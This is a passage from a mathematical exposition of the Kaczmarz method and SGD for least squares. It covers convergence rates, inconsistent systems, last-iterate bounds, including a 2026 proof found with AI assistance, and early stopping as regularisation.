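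The squared-norm probabilities are also used partly because they simplify the proof. Multiplying both sides of an equation by 10 doesn't change its hyperplane or the projections onto it. But if the first equation in the example becomes 10 w_1 + 10 w_3 = 10, the solver draws it 99% of the time. Most steps then repeat the previous projection, and the guaranteed factor worsens from 0.75 to about 0.993. Drawing both rows with equal probability avoids the problem here.

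### Kaczmarz as stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the full gradient with the gradient for one random example. For squared error, the update is

w_(t+1) = w_t - η (x_i · w_t - y_i) x_i.

Bandeira and colleagues compare this update with the Kaczmarz update. The two are identical when η = 1/||x_i||^2, which is a constant step size if all inputs have the same norm. In the example, SGD with η = 1/2 is Kaczmarz's method.

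When the norms differ, the equivalence needs a weighting of the rows, which Needell, Srebro and Ward (2013), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent, Weighted Sampling, and the Randomized Kaczmarz algorithm*, work out. Suppose the solver draws row i with probability p_i. For the average of the random gradients to equal the full gradient X^T (Xw - y), it must divide the gradient of the drawn example by p_i. With p_i = ||x_i||^2 / ||X||_F^2, the random gradient becomes

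||X||_F^2 (x_i · w - y_i) x_i / ||x_i||^2,

and a constant step of 1/||X||_F^2 gives exactly the Kaczmarz update. Two lines of research that had hardly referred to each other, one on linear systems and one on training models, had been analysing the same algorithm. Averaged over the draw, a Kaczmarz step is also a full gradient descent step with η = 1/||X||_F^2.

Under uniform sampling, the longest input limits the step size, since a step with η > 2/||x_i||^2 makes the residual on example i larger. If the first equation in the earlier example is multiplied by 10, the squared norms are 200 and 2. The step η = 1/200 then fits the first equation exactly but corrects only 1% of the residual on the second. Needell and colleagues show that weighting the draws makes the number of steps depend on the average squared norm instead of the largest.

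Kaczmarz's method with uniform draws is also SGD, but on a different objective, in which each equation is divided by the norm of its input. If a perfect fit exists, the division doesn't change the endpoint, because rescaled equations have the same solutions and the same row space. If none exists, the division changes the relative weight of the errors and therefore the solution.

### Why a constant step size works

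Near the minimum of the loss, the full gradient is close to zero, but the gradients for single examples need not be, because they cancel only on average. With a constant step size, SGD therefore normally keeps jumping from one side of the minimum to the other, a problem that gradient descent does not normally have. The standard remedy is to shrink the steps over time, which slows convergence.

At a perfect fit, however, every residual is zero, so every example's gradient is zero as well. Whichever row the solver draws at w+, the update is zero. The sampling noise also fades as the weights approach a perfect fit. With the Kaczmarz weighting, the mean squared length of the random gradient is

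Σ_i p_i ||(x_i · w - y_i) x_i / p_i||^2 = ||X||_F^2 ||Xw - y||^2,

which is proportional to the training loss. The noise and the loss go to zero together, and the step size can stay where it is.

Needell and colleagues give a bound that covers both situations. Let μ be the smallest curvature of the average loss (along the row space, when d exceeds n), M the largest curvature of any single example's loss, and G the mean squared length of the single-example gradients at the minimum w_min. For step sizes η below 1/M, the expected squared distance to w_min after t steps is at most

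(1 - 2ημ(1 - ηM))^t ||w_0 - w_min||^2 + ηG / (μ(1 - ηM)).

The first term goes to zero geometrically, and the second does not depend on t. If all the examples share a minimiser, G is zero and only the first term remains. Needell and colleagues credit Bach and Moulines with an earlier proof of geometric convergence in this case, with a worse dependence on the curvatures.

For squared error with a perfect fit, the one-step calculation from the Strohmer-Vershynin proof gives a direct result for plain SGD. With uniform draws, the expected squared error shrinks at each step by a factor of at most

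1 - η(2 - ηm) s_min^2 / n,

where m is the largest squared norm of any input. Any constant step below 2/m therefore reaches w+ from a zero start. For the example with η = 1/2 the factor is 3/4 again, and with η = 0.1 it is 0.91. These are statements about many passes through the data. After a single pass the weights are usually still some way from w+.

### Noisy labels do not make the equations inconsistent

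The noise from drawing random examples affects whether SGD converges, but random errors in the labels do not.

A system of linear equations is inconsistent only if some linear combination of the left-hand sides cancels to zero while the same combination of the labels does not. For example, if the same input appears twice with labels 1 and 2, subtracting one equation from the other gives 0 = 1. If the rows are linearly independent, as they usually are when d exceeds n, no such cancellation is possible, so the system has a solution whatever the labels are.

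With the corrupted labels (1, 2) from the previous section, Kaczmarz's method starts from zero, passes through (1/2, 0, 1/2), (1/2, 3/4, 5/4) and (1/8, 3/4, 7/8), and converges to (0, 1, 1). After the first step, its squared distance from the limit falls fourfold at each step, as it does with the correct labels.

The solver converges slowly when two equations nearly contradict each other. Let two inputs be (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0.01, 1), with labels 1 and 2. The rows are independent, so a perfect fit exists, but subtracting the equations shows that the second weight must be 100. The hyperplanes are almost parallel, so each switch between rows removes only about 0.005% of the squared error. Over any reasonable number of steps, the solver behaves much as if the two equations contradicted each other.

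### Where the solver stalls

The equations can contradict each other when there are more examples than features, or when inputs repeat. In that case, let w+ be the smallest-norm weight vector that minimises the loss, given by the pseudoinverse, and let r = y - Xw+ be the residuals that no weights can remove.

If we add a third observation to the example with the same input as the first, (1, 0, 1), but with the label 2 instead of 1, the least-squares solution predicts 3/2 for that input and 1 for the other, which gives w+ = (2/3, 1/6, 5/6) and r = (-1/2, 0, 1/2). Kaczmarz's method can't converge to this solution, because each step fits one equation exactly. If it goes through the three rows in order, its iterates approach a cycle between (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (5/6, 1/3, 7/6).

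With random rows, the weights wander around w+ without settling. The earlier proof needs only one change. A step on row i removes the error along x_i but now adds a new error of length |r_i| / ||x_i|| in the same direction. Averaged over the rows, this adds ||r||^2 / ||X||_F^2 to the expected squared error at every step. Summing the contributions, each shrunk by the steps that follow it, gives the bound

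E||w_t - w+||^2 ≤ (1 - s_min^2 / ||X||_F^2)^t ||w_0 - w+||^2 + ||r||^2 / s_min^2.

Zouzias and Freris prove this bound for any start in the row space, building on Needell's 2010 result for systems with a unique least-squares solution. With r = 0 the bound reduces to the earlier theorem. Numerical analysts call the last term, or its square root, the convergence horizon. In the example with three observations the last term is about 0.39, but the mean squared distance settles at 2/15, or about 0.13, so the bound is loose there.

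Bergou and colleagues examine the choice of w+ as the centre of this region. Earlier work often measured distance from the solution of a hypothetical noiseless system. They show that the bound holds around any reference point, with the residuals at that point in place of r, and that the least-squares solution of the noisy system gives the smallest radius. Unless the algorithm is changed, a user can generally expect to get only near the least-squares fit of the noisy data. The solver would recover the noiseless solution only if the noise took a special form.

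### Repairs for inconsistent systems

The simplest fix is to take shorter steps. If the solver moves only a fraction c of the way to each hyperplane, the horizon in Needell and colleagues' bound shrinks roughly in proportion to c for small c, but the rate of progress falls in the same way. A solver that decreases c over time can converge fully, though no longer at a geometric rate.

Averaging is another option. The individual weights keep jumping, but their expected value follows gradient descent and converges to w+. Epperly, Goldshlager and Webber (2024), in *Randomized Kaczmarz with tail averaging*, therefore discard an initial stretch of b steps and return the mean of the weights from the remaining t - b. Writing K for ||X||_F^2 / s_min^2, they bound the expected squared error by

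(1 - 1/K)^b ||w_0 - w+||^2 + ((2K - 1) / (t - b)) ||r||^2 / s_min^2.

The horizon is now multiplied by a factor that shrinks like 1/t. In a test that fitted a polynomial with 25 coefficients to a million noisy data points, the averaged weights reached an error well below the level at which plain randomised Kaczmarz stalled. They also beat the version with shorter steps. The test read as many rows as a single pass would.

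Extended Kaczmarz corrects the labels instead. Popa introduced a deterministic version, and Zouzias and Freris randomised it. Alongside the weights, the solver keeps a vector z of length n, which starts at y. At each step it draws a random column of X (one feature's values across all examples) and removes from z its component along that column. Over time, z converges to r, the part of y that no combination of the features can produce. Meanwhile, the solver takes ordinary Kaczmarz steps on the labels y - z. In the example with three observations, z tends to (-1/2, 0, 1/2) and the corrected labels to (3/2, 1, 3/2), which are consistent. The weights converge geometrically to w+, whatever the rank of X.

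The drawback is the need for column access. Data often arrive or are stored one example at a time, and Epperly and colleagues consider column operations impractical for the largest problems. They also show that, for some noisy problems, no method that reads only rows can achieve an error below order 1/t. This limit can apply only until the method has read every row, because it then has all the information in the data.

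Xie, Qi and Han (2026), in *Efficient variance reduction for randomized Kaczmarz methods via residual-tracking control variates*, use this. Subtracting r_i from each label i would give a consistent system for the Kaczmarz steps, but r is unknown. Their method therefore keeps a running estimate of each r_i and updates it whenever it draws row i. It needs only row access, a constant step size and about n + d extra stored numbers, and it converges geometrically to w+ even when X does not have full rank.

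None of this helps when the rows are independent. The features can then fit any labels exactly, so extended Kaczmarz would use half its computation driving z to zero. Averaging would make the estimate worse, since the mean includes older weights that are typically further from w+ than the latest ones.

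## How fast the random solvers converge, and which directions come first

The Strohmer-Vershynin bound gives one rate for the whole error, set by the smallest singular value. In practice, randomised Kaczmarz often makes most of its progress early, at a much faster rate. The bound covers the worst case, in which the error lies entirely along the weakest singular direction. The average error shrinks faster along the other directions.

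### The average error along each direction

Write e_t = w_t - w+ for the error, as before. Under squared-norm sampling, a Kaczmarz step is on average a gradient descent step with η = 1/||X||_F^2, so it multiplies the average error along v_i by 1 - s_i^2 / ||X||_F^2. After t steps,

E[v_i · e_t] = (1 - s_i^2 / ||X||_F^2)^t (v_i · e_0).

Steinerberger (2020), in *Randomized Kaczmarz converges along small singular vectors*, concludes that the error shrinks fastest along singular vectors with large singular values, and that the remaining error generically aligns with the singular vector for the smallest nonzero singular value.

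In the running example, ||X||_F^2 = 4, so the factors are 1/4 along v_1 and 3/4 along v_2. After ten steps, the average error has about 0.000001 of its original component along v_1 and 0.056 of its component along v_2. For y = (1, 2), the average weights are

(1 - (1/4)^t)(1/2, 1/2, 1) + (1 - (3/4)^t)(-1/2, 1/2, 0),

which are the weights of gradient descent with η = 1/4.

### Single runs

Averaging over runs can hide errors that cancel. With y = (1, 2), half of the runs draw the second example first and reach w+ = (0, 1, 1) exactly after one step. The others move to (1/2, 0, 1/2). The average after one step is (1/4, 1/2, 3/4), but no run has these weights.

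After every step, the error is perpendicular to the input the solver has just used. In the example, the error is then at 30 degrees to v_2 and 60 degrees to v_1, so a quarter of the squared error lies along v_1 however long the solver runs. With y = (1, 1), the root-mean-square component along v_1 is still about 3% of its original size after ten steps, while the average component is about 0.0001%.

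The identity for the average therefore does not carry over to squares. Steinerberger (2022) points out in *Approximate Solutions of Linear Systems at a Universal Rate* that if it did, an error that starts with no component along v_i would never acquire one. But with y = (1, 1), where w+ lies along v_1, the first step creates an error along v_2. The paper leaves open how close the components of a single run stay to their averages.

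Jiao, Jin and Lu (2018), in *Preasymptotic Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz Method*, do bound the mean squares, for groups of directions. They separate the L strongest directions, which they call low-frequency, from the weaker, high-frequency rest. Let S be the squared error along the strong directions and W the squared error along the weak ones, and define

c_1 = s_L^2 / ||X||_F^2, c_2 = (s_(L+1)^2 + ... + s_n^2) / ||X||_F^2.

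If S and W are the strong and weak errors before a step, the expected strong error after it is at most (1 - c_1)S + c_2 W, and the expected weak error is at most c_2 S + (1 + c_2)W. The c_2 terms account for error that moves between the groups. These bounds also hold for systems with more unknowns than equations.

Suppose that ten squared singular values equal 10 and ninety equal 0.01. Then c_1 is about 0.1 and c_2 about 0.009. The strong error falls by about 10% per step, apart from a small contribution from the weak error, whereas the Strohmer-Vershynin factor of 0.9999 guarantees only a 0.01% decrease per step in the total error. If w+ lies mostly in the strong directions, the solver gets close to it within a few dozen steps. With noisy labels, the weights typically approach the true weights during this phase and drift away later, which makes early stopping useful.

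Progress slows once weak directions dominate the error, and the error's direction then hardly changes from step to step. The expected squared cosine of the angle between successive errors is 1 - ||X e_t||^2 / (||X||_F^2 ||e_t||^2), which is close to 1 when the error lies mostly along weak directions. Steinerberger asked whether a solver could exploit this. *Randomized Kaczmarz with geometrically smoothed momentum* (2024) shows that a suitable momentum term speeds up convergence along singular vectors with small singular values.

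### Training error in the early phase

As with gradient descent, the training error can become small while the weights are still far from w+. Steinerberger (2020), in *On the Regularization Effect of Stochastic Gradient Descent Applied to Least Squares*, ran randomised Kaczmarz on a random 100-by-100 matrix with rows of norm 1 and all labels equal to 1. The residual norm fell quickly and then levelled off. After 20,000 steps the predictions were close to the labels, but the weights had norm 28, whereas the exact solution had norm 128.

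The same paper bounds what one step does to the training error. Let r = y - Xw_t be the current residuals and let α be the largest value of ||X x_j||^2 / ||x_j||^2 over the rows. The expected squared residual after the next step is at most

(1 + α/||X||_F^2) ||r||^2 - (2/||X||_F^2) ||X^T r||^2.

For residuals along u_i, the bound is a factor of 1 + (α - 2s_i^2)/||X||_F^2, so it guarantees a decrease only if s_i^2 exceeds α/2.

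In the example, α = 5/2, and the bound holds with equality. The factors are 1/8 for u_1 and 9/8 for u_2. With the labels (1, 1), the first step reduces the squared residual from 2 to 1/4. With the labels (1, -1), which lie along u_2, it raises the squared residual from 2 to 9/4, whichever row the solver draws. The training error of randomised Kaczmarz can therefore go up, but the solver never moves away from w+. In this step, the squared distance to w+ falls from 2 to 3/2.

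### Fixed order against random order

A solver that sweeps through the rows in a fixed order multiplies the error by the same matrix in every sweep. *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (Yu and Diakonikolas, 2026) uses this to derive exact worst-case rates and a simpler bound. With every row scaled to length 1, each sweep multiplies the squared distance to the limit by at most C/(C + s^2), where s is the smallest nonzero singular value of the scaled matrix and C is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between all pairs of rows.

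In the example, C = 1/4 and s^2 = 1/2, so the bound is 1/3, and the true worst case is 1/4. Two random steps guarantee only 9/16. If all rows are perpendicular, C = 0 and one sweep solves the system. With 100 perpendicular rows, a random solver needs about 520 draws on average to draw every row at least once. Yu and Diakonikolas argue that this explains why the fixed order does well in many inverse problems, where rows are often weakly correlated.

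Taking the rows in a fixed order is slow when neighbouring rows are nearly parallel. In an example from Jiao and colleagues with two features, the rows point in n evenly spaced directions around a circle. With random draws, the expected squared error halves at every step for any n. In fixed order with n = 100, the squared error takes about 175 steps to halve.

### The average of the weights and the last weights

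The remaining question is how small the training error must be after T steps when s_n may be arbitrarily close to zero. For an average of the weights the answer is short. The proof of the Strohmer-Vershynin theorem contains the identity

E||X e_t||^2 = ||X||_F^2 (E||e_t||^2 - E||e_(t+1)||^2).

The expected squared residual is therefore proportional to the next drop in the expected squared distance. Starting from zero, these drops sum to at most ||w+||^2, so the expected squared residual, averaged over the first T weight vectors, is at most ||X||_F^2 ||w+||^2 / T. The squared residual is convex in the weights, so the same bound holds for the mean of those weight vectors.

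In practice, most users keep the last weights instead of averaging them, and since the training error can rise, the last weights may be worse than the average. Steinerberger's 2022 paper proved that some sequence of rows reaches this rate up to a logarithmic factor, and suggested that random rows do too. In a test on the 1000-by-1000 Hilbert matrix, whose condition number is roughly 10^1500, the residual norm fell roughly like 1/√T, and no residual exceeded about 0.02 after 10,000 steps.

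An early guarantee for the last weights was of order T^(-1/4). Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025) improved it to T^(-1/2), up to logarithmic factors, in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*. In April 2026, Michał Dereziński and Xiaoyu Dong proved a rate slightly faster than T^(-3/4) in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*. They also showed that their proof method could not give an exponent above about 0.753, because it replaces a matrix by a looser upper bound at each step.

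### The theorem of June 2026

Two months later, Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, reached the full rate. From a zero start, the last weights of randomised Kaczmarz satisfy

E||X w_T - y||^2 ≤ 3 ||X||_F^2 ||w||^2 / T

for any perfect fit w. The bound is tightest when w = w+. In the example with y = (1, 1), it is 8/T for w+, 12/T for the sparse solution (0, 0, 1) and 24/T for (1, 1, 0).

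By the identity above, the theorem is about the last drop in squared distance. If every step multiplied the squared distance by the same number p between 0 and 1, the drops would be 1 - p, p(1 - p), p^2(1 - p) and so on. These drops decrease, so the last of T + 1 drops is at most their average, which is at most 1/(T + 1). Actual drops need not decrease. With the labels (1, -1) in the example, the expected drop is 1/2 at the first step and 9/16 at the second.

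The proof gets round this by deleting steps. Let step t multiply the squared distance by a random factor p_t, drawn independently from the same distribution each time. If one deletes any single step from a run of T + 1 steps, T independent draws remain, which are statistically the same as a run of T steps. The expected last drop is therefore the average effect of a deletion,

(1/(T + 1)) E[Σ_t (1 - p_t) × (product of all the other factors)].

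The sum is at most 1 for any choice of factors, because it is the probability that exactly one of T + 1 independent trials fails, where p_t is the probability that the t-th trial succeeds. So the last drop is at most 1/(T + 1), even though the drops need not decrease in any particular run.

In the real problem, projection matrices that do not commute replace the factors. The proof bounds the corresponding sum with a classical estimate from complex analysis. Because the squared distance contains the product of projections twice, the sum splits into three parts, each of size at most 1, which gives the constant 3.

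AI systems found this proof. Dereziński and Dong first asked ChatGPT Pro 5.5, which replied after 93 minutes that the problem appeared to be open. Gemini Deep Think 3.1 answered that the bound was true, but its argument had gaps and cited a theorem that does not exist. But it also connected the problem to a branch of operator theory that the two researchers did not know. They summarised that idea for ChatGPT, which produced a complete, elementary proof that they checked themselves.

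For gradient descent, the bound in Clason's book is about s_1^2 ||w+||^2 / t after t steps, each of which reads all n examples. After t passes through the data, the Kaczmarz bound is 3 (||X||_F^2 / n) ||w+||^2 / t. This bound uses the average squared singular value instead of the largest, so it is at most three times the gradient descent bound and can be much smaller.

### Small training error and distance to w+

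The theorem contains no condition number, but ||w+|| can be large for the same reason that a condition number is. For the two nearly parallel inputs of the previous section, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0.01, 1), labels of 1 and 1 give ||w+||^2 = 1/2 and a bound of 6/T. Labels of 1 and 2 make the second weight of w+ 100 and the bound about 120,000/T. After 40,000 steps with these labels, the bound is 3 and the true expected squared residual is about 0.37, but the root-mean-square distance to w+ is still about 60. Label noise can have the same effect, because it inflates w+ along the weak directions.

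To get from the training error to the distance, one divides by the smallest stretch that X applies to any error. *A Unified Framework for Randomized Row-Action Methods for Structured Data Fitting* (2026) states this as a general condition for problems with constraints on the weights. In plain regression from a zero start, the error stays in the row space, so ||e_T||^2 ≤ ||X e_T||^2 / s_n^2. Applied to the new theorem, this bounds the expected squared distance by

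3 ||X||_F^2 ||w+||^2 / (s_n^2 T).

The new bound on the squared distance to w+ is always weaker than the Strohmer-Vershynin bound. Writing c for T s_n^2 / ||X||_F^2, the new bound is 3/c of the initial squared distance, while the old one is at most e^(-c) of it, which is smaller for every c > 0. The new theorem does improve the guarantee on the training error.

### Other ways of sampling and other step sizes

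If the solver draws all rows with equal probability, Dereziński and Dong obtain the bound 3n s_1^2 ||w+||^2 / T. This can be much larger than the bound for squared-norm sampling, because ||X||_F^2 is at most n s_1^2 and can be much smaller. In the example, both rows have the same norm, so the two kinds of sampling are identical. The constant is still 18 in the uniform bound and 12 in the squared-norm bound, so the uniform bound is looser than it needs to be.

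Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, gave a simpler proof in October that covers more step sizes. Let β be the largest curvature of any single example's loss, which in uniform SGD for regression is the largest squared norm of an input. The June proof covered step sizes only up to the "greedy" step 1/β, while the new proof gives a rate of order 1/T for every constant step below 2/β. The constant in this rate grows quickly near the upper limit, with the bound on the average loss over the examples rising from 4.5β||w+||^2/T at the greedy step to about 2,100β||w+||^2/T at 1.9/β. For Kaczmarz the constant is 9 instead of 3, but the result allows any sampling probabilities if one weights the squared residuals to match.

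Schliserman and Koren's proof also deletes steps, but it replaces the complex analysis with standard tools from convex optimisation, which also work for smooth convex losses other than squared error. For these losses, deleting blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps gives a rate of log^3 T / T. Known lower bounds rule out anything faster than 1/T, and Schliserman and Koren leave open whether the logarithms are necessary. If no weights fit every example, their bound has an additional term that, like the convergence horizon of Kaczmarz, does not go to zero at a constant step size.

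### Fresh examples instead of repeated ones

The June theorem also applies when the solver never sees the same example twice. Suppose each step of SGD uses a new random input x with an exact label x · w*, that no input has a squared norm above R, and that the step size is 1/R. Dereziński and Dong show that, from a zero start, half the expected squared error on a new example is at most

3R ||w*||^2 / (T + 1).

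T counts both steps and training examples, so the bound concerns prediction on new data. It does not depend on the number of features d and holds even when T is much smaller than d. It settles a question that Berthier, Bach and Gaillard raised in 2020 and matches their lower bound up to a constant.

This result requires exact labels. If the dataset is fixed and its rows are independent, some weight vector fits even noisy labels perfectly, so the theorem for repeated examples still applies. But no single weight vector fits every label in an endless supply of fresh noisy examples, so this result no longer applies.

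The bound also does not imply that the weights are close to w*. Along a feature direction with variance 0.0001, an error of 10 in the weights adds only 0.01 to the expected squared error, so SGD may leave such directions almost untouched and still predict well. The weights need not be close to w+, the minimum-norm fit of the T examples, either, because a single pass of SGD corrects each residual only once, whereas w+ fits all T labels at the same time.

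## Stopping early: the number of iterations as a penalty

A solver that stops after finitely many steps has fitted some directions of the data almost completely and others hardly at all. For gradient descent from zero, the component of the weights along v_i after t steps is that of w+ multiplied by

1 - (1 - η s_i^2)^t.

Numerical analysts call this fraction a filter factor. For ridge regression, the filter factor is s_i^2 / (s_i^2 + λ). Both factors are smallest along the weak directions, and taking more steps raises the first much as lowering λ raises the second.

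### Matching time to penalty

The comparison is simplest for gradient flow, the limit of very small steps. If T = ηt is the total time, the fraction becomes

1 - exp(-s_i^2 T).

If the ridge penalty is λ = 1/T and x = s_i^2 T, gradient flow leaves a fraction e^(-x) of the i-th component unfitted, and ridge leaves 1/(1 + x). Both methods fit a fraction of about x when x is small and nearly all of the component when x is large. They differ in between, and no choice of λ makes them agree for all singular values at once.

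For the running example with y = (1, 2), stopping at T = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 2:

| Method | Fraction along v_1 | Fraction along v_2 | Weights | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, T = 0.5 | 0.777 | 0.393 | (0.19, 0.59, 0.78) | 0.97 and 1.36 |
| Ridge, λ = 2 | 0.600 | 0.333 | (0.13, 0.47, 0.60) | 0.73 and 1.07 |
| Minimum-norm solution | 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 and 2 |

Gradient flow always recovers at least as large a fraction of each component of the minimum-norm solution as the matched ridge solution does, because e^x is at least 1 + x. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 reaches T = 0.5 after five steps and recovers slightly more than gradient flow, with fractions 0.832 and 0.410.

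Early stopping is also exactly equivalent to a penalty if the penalty may differ between directions. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) shows that gradient flow at time T minimises the squared error plus a penalty of s_i^2 / (exp(s_i^2 T) - 1) on the squared component along v_i. In the example, this penalty is 0.86 along v_1 and 1.54 along v_2, while ridge uses 2 for both. The early-stopping penalty is close to 1/T for the weakest directions and smaller for the strong ones.

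### The factor of 1.69

Ali and colleagues compare the two methods by their estimation risk, E||w - w*||^2, for labels y = Xw* + ε, where the noise has variance σ^2. The matrix X is fixed and can be anything. The risk of gradient flow along v_i is

e^(-2x) (v_i · w*)^2 + (1 - e^(-x))^2 σ^2 / s_i^2.

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from the part of w* that the solver has not yet fitted. The second is the variance, which comes from the noise it has fitted. For ridge, 1/(1 + x) replaces e^(-x), and x/(1 + x) replaces 1 - e^(-x). The null-space part of w* adds the same amount to both risks.

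Gradient flow has the smaller bias in every direction, since e^(-x) ≤ 1/(1 + x). Its variance is larger by the square of

(1 - e^(-x))(1 + x)/x.

This ratio is close to 1 for very small and very large x, and it peaks at 1.2985 near x = 1.8. The square of this peak is 1.6862, so the risk of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of the matched ridge solution for every X, w* and T.

In the example, let w* = (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) and T = 0.5. The risk is 0.033 + 0.356σ^2 for gradient flow and 0.107 + 0.231σ^2 for ridge. Ridge has lower risk if σ^2 exceeds about 0.59, and at σ^2 = 1 the risk of gradient flow is 1.15 times that of ridge. The risk of w+ is 1.333σ^2, so running gradient flow to convergence gives lower risk than stopping at T = 0.5 only if σ^2 is below about 0.034.

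The constant 1.69 in a bound of this kind could not be lowered below 1. Gradient flow at any time T is the optimal estimator for one particular normal prior on w*, so ridge cannot beat it for every w*. In simulations by Ali and colleagues with 500 examples and 1,000 Gaussian features, the ratio was at most 1.22 along the whole path. When they matched the two methods by the norm of the weights instead of by λ = 1/T, it was at most 1.005.

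The result for new data is weaker. Excess risk weights the errors by the feature covariance Σ, whose principal directions generally differ from the v_i. Errors along different v_i then interact, and for a particular w* they may cancel for ridge but not for gradient flow. Ali and colleagues therefore prove the 1.69 bound for prediction error only on average over an isotropic prior, in which w* is random with mean zero and covariance (r^2/d) I. This prior favours no direction, although in practice one often hopes that w* lies mostly along directions of high variance. Ali and colleagues leave open whether the bound holds for each fixed w*.

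Under the isotropic prior, the risk of optimally tuned gradient flow is between 1 and 1.22 times that of optimally tuned ridge. The ratio can't fall below 1 because, for normally distributed weights and noise, the optimally tuned ridge solution is the optimal estimator.

### Semi-convergence

The bias falls with time and the variance rises, so the total error usually falls and then rises. Researchers on inverse problems call this semi-convergence, a term that Elfving and co-authors trace to Frank Natterer.

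The example with the corrupted label shows the effect. The true weights are (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), and the recorded labels are (1, 2) instead of (1, 1). Gradient descent with η = 0.1 gives:

| Steps | Squared distance to w* | Norm of the residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.072 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.352 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.552 | 0.09 |
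| limit | 0.667 | 0 |

The weights after three steps are much closer to w* than the minimum-norm solution is. The training error falls at every step, so it does not show where the turning point is.

Elfving, Nikazad and Hansen (2010), in *Semi-Convergence and Relaxation Parameters for a Class of SIRT Algorithms*, analyse this for a family of solvers that includes Landweber's iteration. They split the error into an iteration error, which would be there even without noise, and a noise error. Along v_i, the noise error is

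(1 - (1 - η s_i^2)^t) (u_i · ε) / s_i.

As long as tη s_i^2 is small, noise contributes about tη s_i (u_i · ε) to the solution along the i-th right singular vector. This depends on the product tη, so halving the step size and doubling the number of steps changes almost nothing. For a given t, noise is amplified most at an intermediate singular value. As t grows, this peak moves towards smaller singular values and gets higher. After many steps its height is about 0.64 √(ηt), until the peak reaches the smallest singular value in the data.

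Elfving and colleagues use the formula to choose step sizes, which they call relaxation parameters, that limit the noise error. In one of their rules, the step size falls from 1.33/s_1^2 at the second iteration to about 0.26/s_1^2 at the tenth, then roughly in proportion to 1/t. They estimate that the noise error then stays below about √2 ||ε|| / s_1. This estimate treats the step size as nearly constant, and they leave a rigorous bound as an open problem. The estimate cannot hold indefinitely, because they also prove that the iterates converge to the least-squares solution for the noisy labels, where the noise error can be as large as ||ε|| / s_n. The rule slows the growth of the noise error, which makes the exact stopping point less important.

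### Kaczmarz's method on noisy data

Kaczmarz's method also shows semi-convergence, but the analysis is harder. A full sweep through the rows multiplies the error by a nonsymmetric matrix, so the method has no filter factors along the v_i. Hansen and Hochstenbach (2026), in *On spectral properties and fast initial convergence of the Kaczmarz method*, work with the eigenvalues of this matrix instead. Error components with eigenvalues near 1 hardly shrink, while those with eigenvalue 0 disappear in one sweep.

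With full projections there is always an eigenvalue of 0, because the first step of the sweep removes any error along the first row. Each later row that is perpendicular to all the rows before it adds another zero eigenvalue. Perpendicular rows are common in tomography, because two X-rays that share no pixels give perpendicular rows. In a test problem with a 32-by-32 image, the first 20 rows were perpendicular to one another. Hansen and Hochstenbach use these zero and near-zero eigenvalues to explain why the method often makes rapid progress in its first few sweeps. This progress depends on the row order and on how much of w+ lies along those first rows.

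The largest eigenvalue in one of their tomography problems was 0.9999998937, so the slowest part of the error would need about 6.5 million sweeps to halve. With noisy data, it would be better to stop earlier, because the remaining sweeps would mostly fit noise.

The noise error usually grows with the number of sweeps, but Hansen and Hochstenbach point out that it can fall at some of them. The eigenvalues λ can be complex, in which case |1 - λ^k| can exceed 1 after k sweeps and then fall again. In tests on a gravity surveying model with 25 draws of the noise, a few of the noise errors dipped in this way, but all 25 total errors fell and then rose.

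They recommend multiplying each projection by a relaxation parameter between 0.4 and 1.8, with 1 as a good default. Values of 0.1 or 0.2 make the sweep nearly symmetric and may reduce oscillations, but slow the method down.

### Early-stopped SGD

Random row selection adds a third kind of error, but Jin and Lu (2018), in *On the Regularizing Property of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that SGD can still serve as a regularisation method. Their step size shrinks like j^(-α) at step j, with α between 0 and 1, and δ is the norm of the noise. If the number of steps k goes to infinity as δ goes to zero, but slowly enough that k^(1-α) δ^2 also goes to zero, the weights converge in mean square to the minimum-norm solution for the noiseless labels.

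This condition has the same form as the estimate for gradient descent. The step sizes add up to a total time of order k^(1-α), and the noise error is at most of order δ times the square root of that time.

Jin and Lu also bound the error after k steps. The bound has a decreasing part, from the unfitted signal and the random draws, and an increasing part, from the label noise. For Landweber's iteration, the decreasing part always falls faster when w* concentrates more strongly on the strong singular directions. For SGD, the guaranteed rate stops improving beyond a certain concentration, because the error from the random draws becomes larger than the error from the unfitted signal. Jin and Lu call this saturation.

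### Rules for stopping

The best stopping time depends on w*, which is unknown. The discrepancy principle, which Vladimir Morozov proposed for inverse problems, uses the size of the noise instead. The true weights leave a residual of exactly the noise, so a solver that has pushed the residual norm below ||ε|| has started to fit noise. The rule is to stop at the first step where

||Xw_t - y|| ≤ C ||ε||,

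with a safety factor C slightly above 1. In the table above, ||ε|| = 1. With C = 1, gradient descent stops after three steps, which happens to be the best moment. With C = 1.2, it stops after two.

The argument ignores that the weights also depend on the noise. By the time the solver has fitted the signal, it has usually fitted some noise too, so the residual at the best moment is smaller than ||ε||. Hansen, Jørgensen and Rasmussen (2021), in *Stopping Rules for Algebraic Iterative Reconstruction Methods in Computed Tomography*, correct for this. If f_t is the sum of the filter factors after t steps, the unfitted noise has an expected squared norm of σ^2 (n - f_t), which is less than σ^2 n. At T = 0.5 in the example, f_t is 1.17 and n is 2, so on average only about 41% of the noise is left in the residual. In two tomography tests, one with more equations than pixels and one with fewer, the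 plain rule stopped Landweber's iteration much too early, and the corrected rule stopped it close to the best iteration.

 *GMRES Methods for Tomographic Reconstruction with an Unmatched Back Projector* (2021) notes that tomography typically lacks a good estimate of the noise level, which both versions of the rule need. If the noise can be arbitrary, no rule that ignores its level can guarantee convergence. For random noise, some rules do without it. Generalised cross-validation picks the iteration that minimises

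||Xw_t - y||^2 / (n - f_t)^2.

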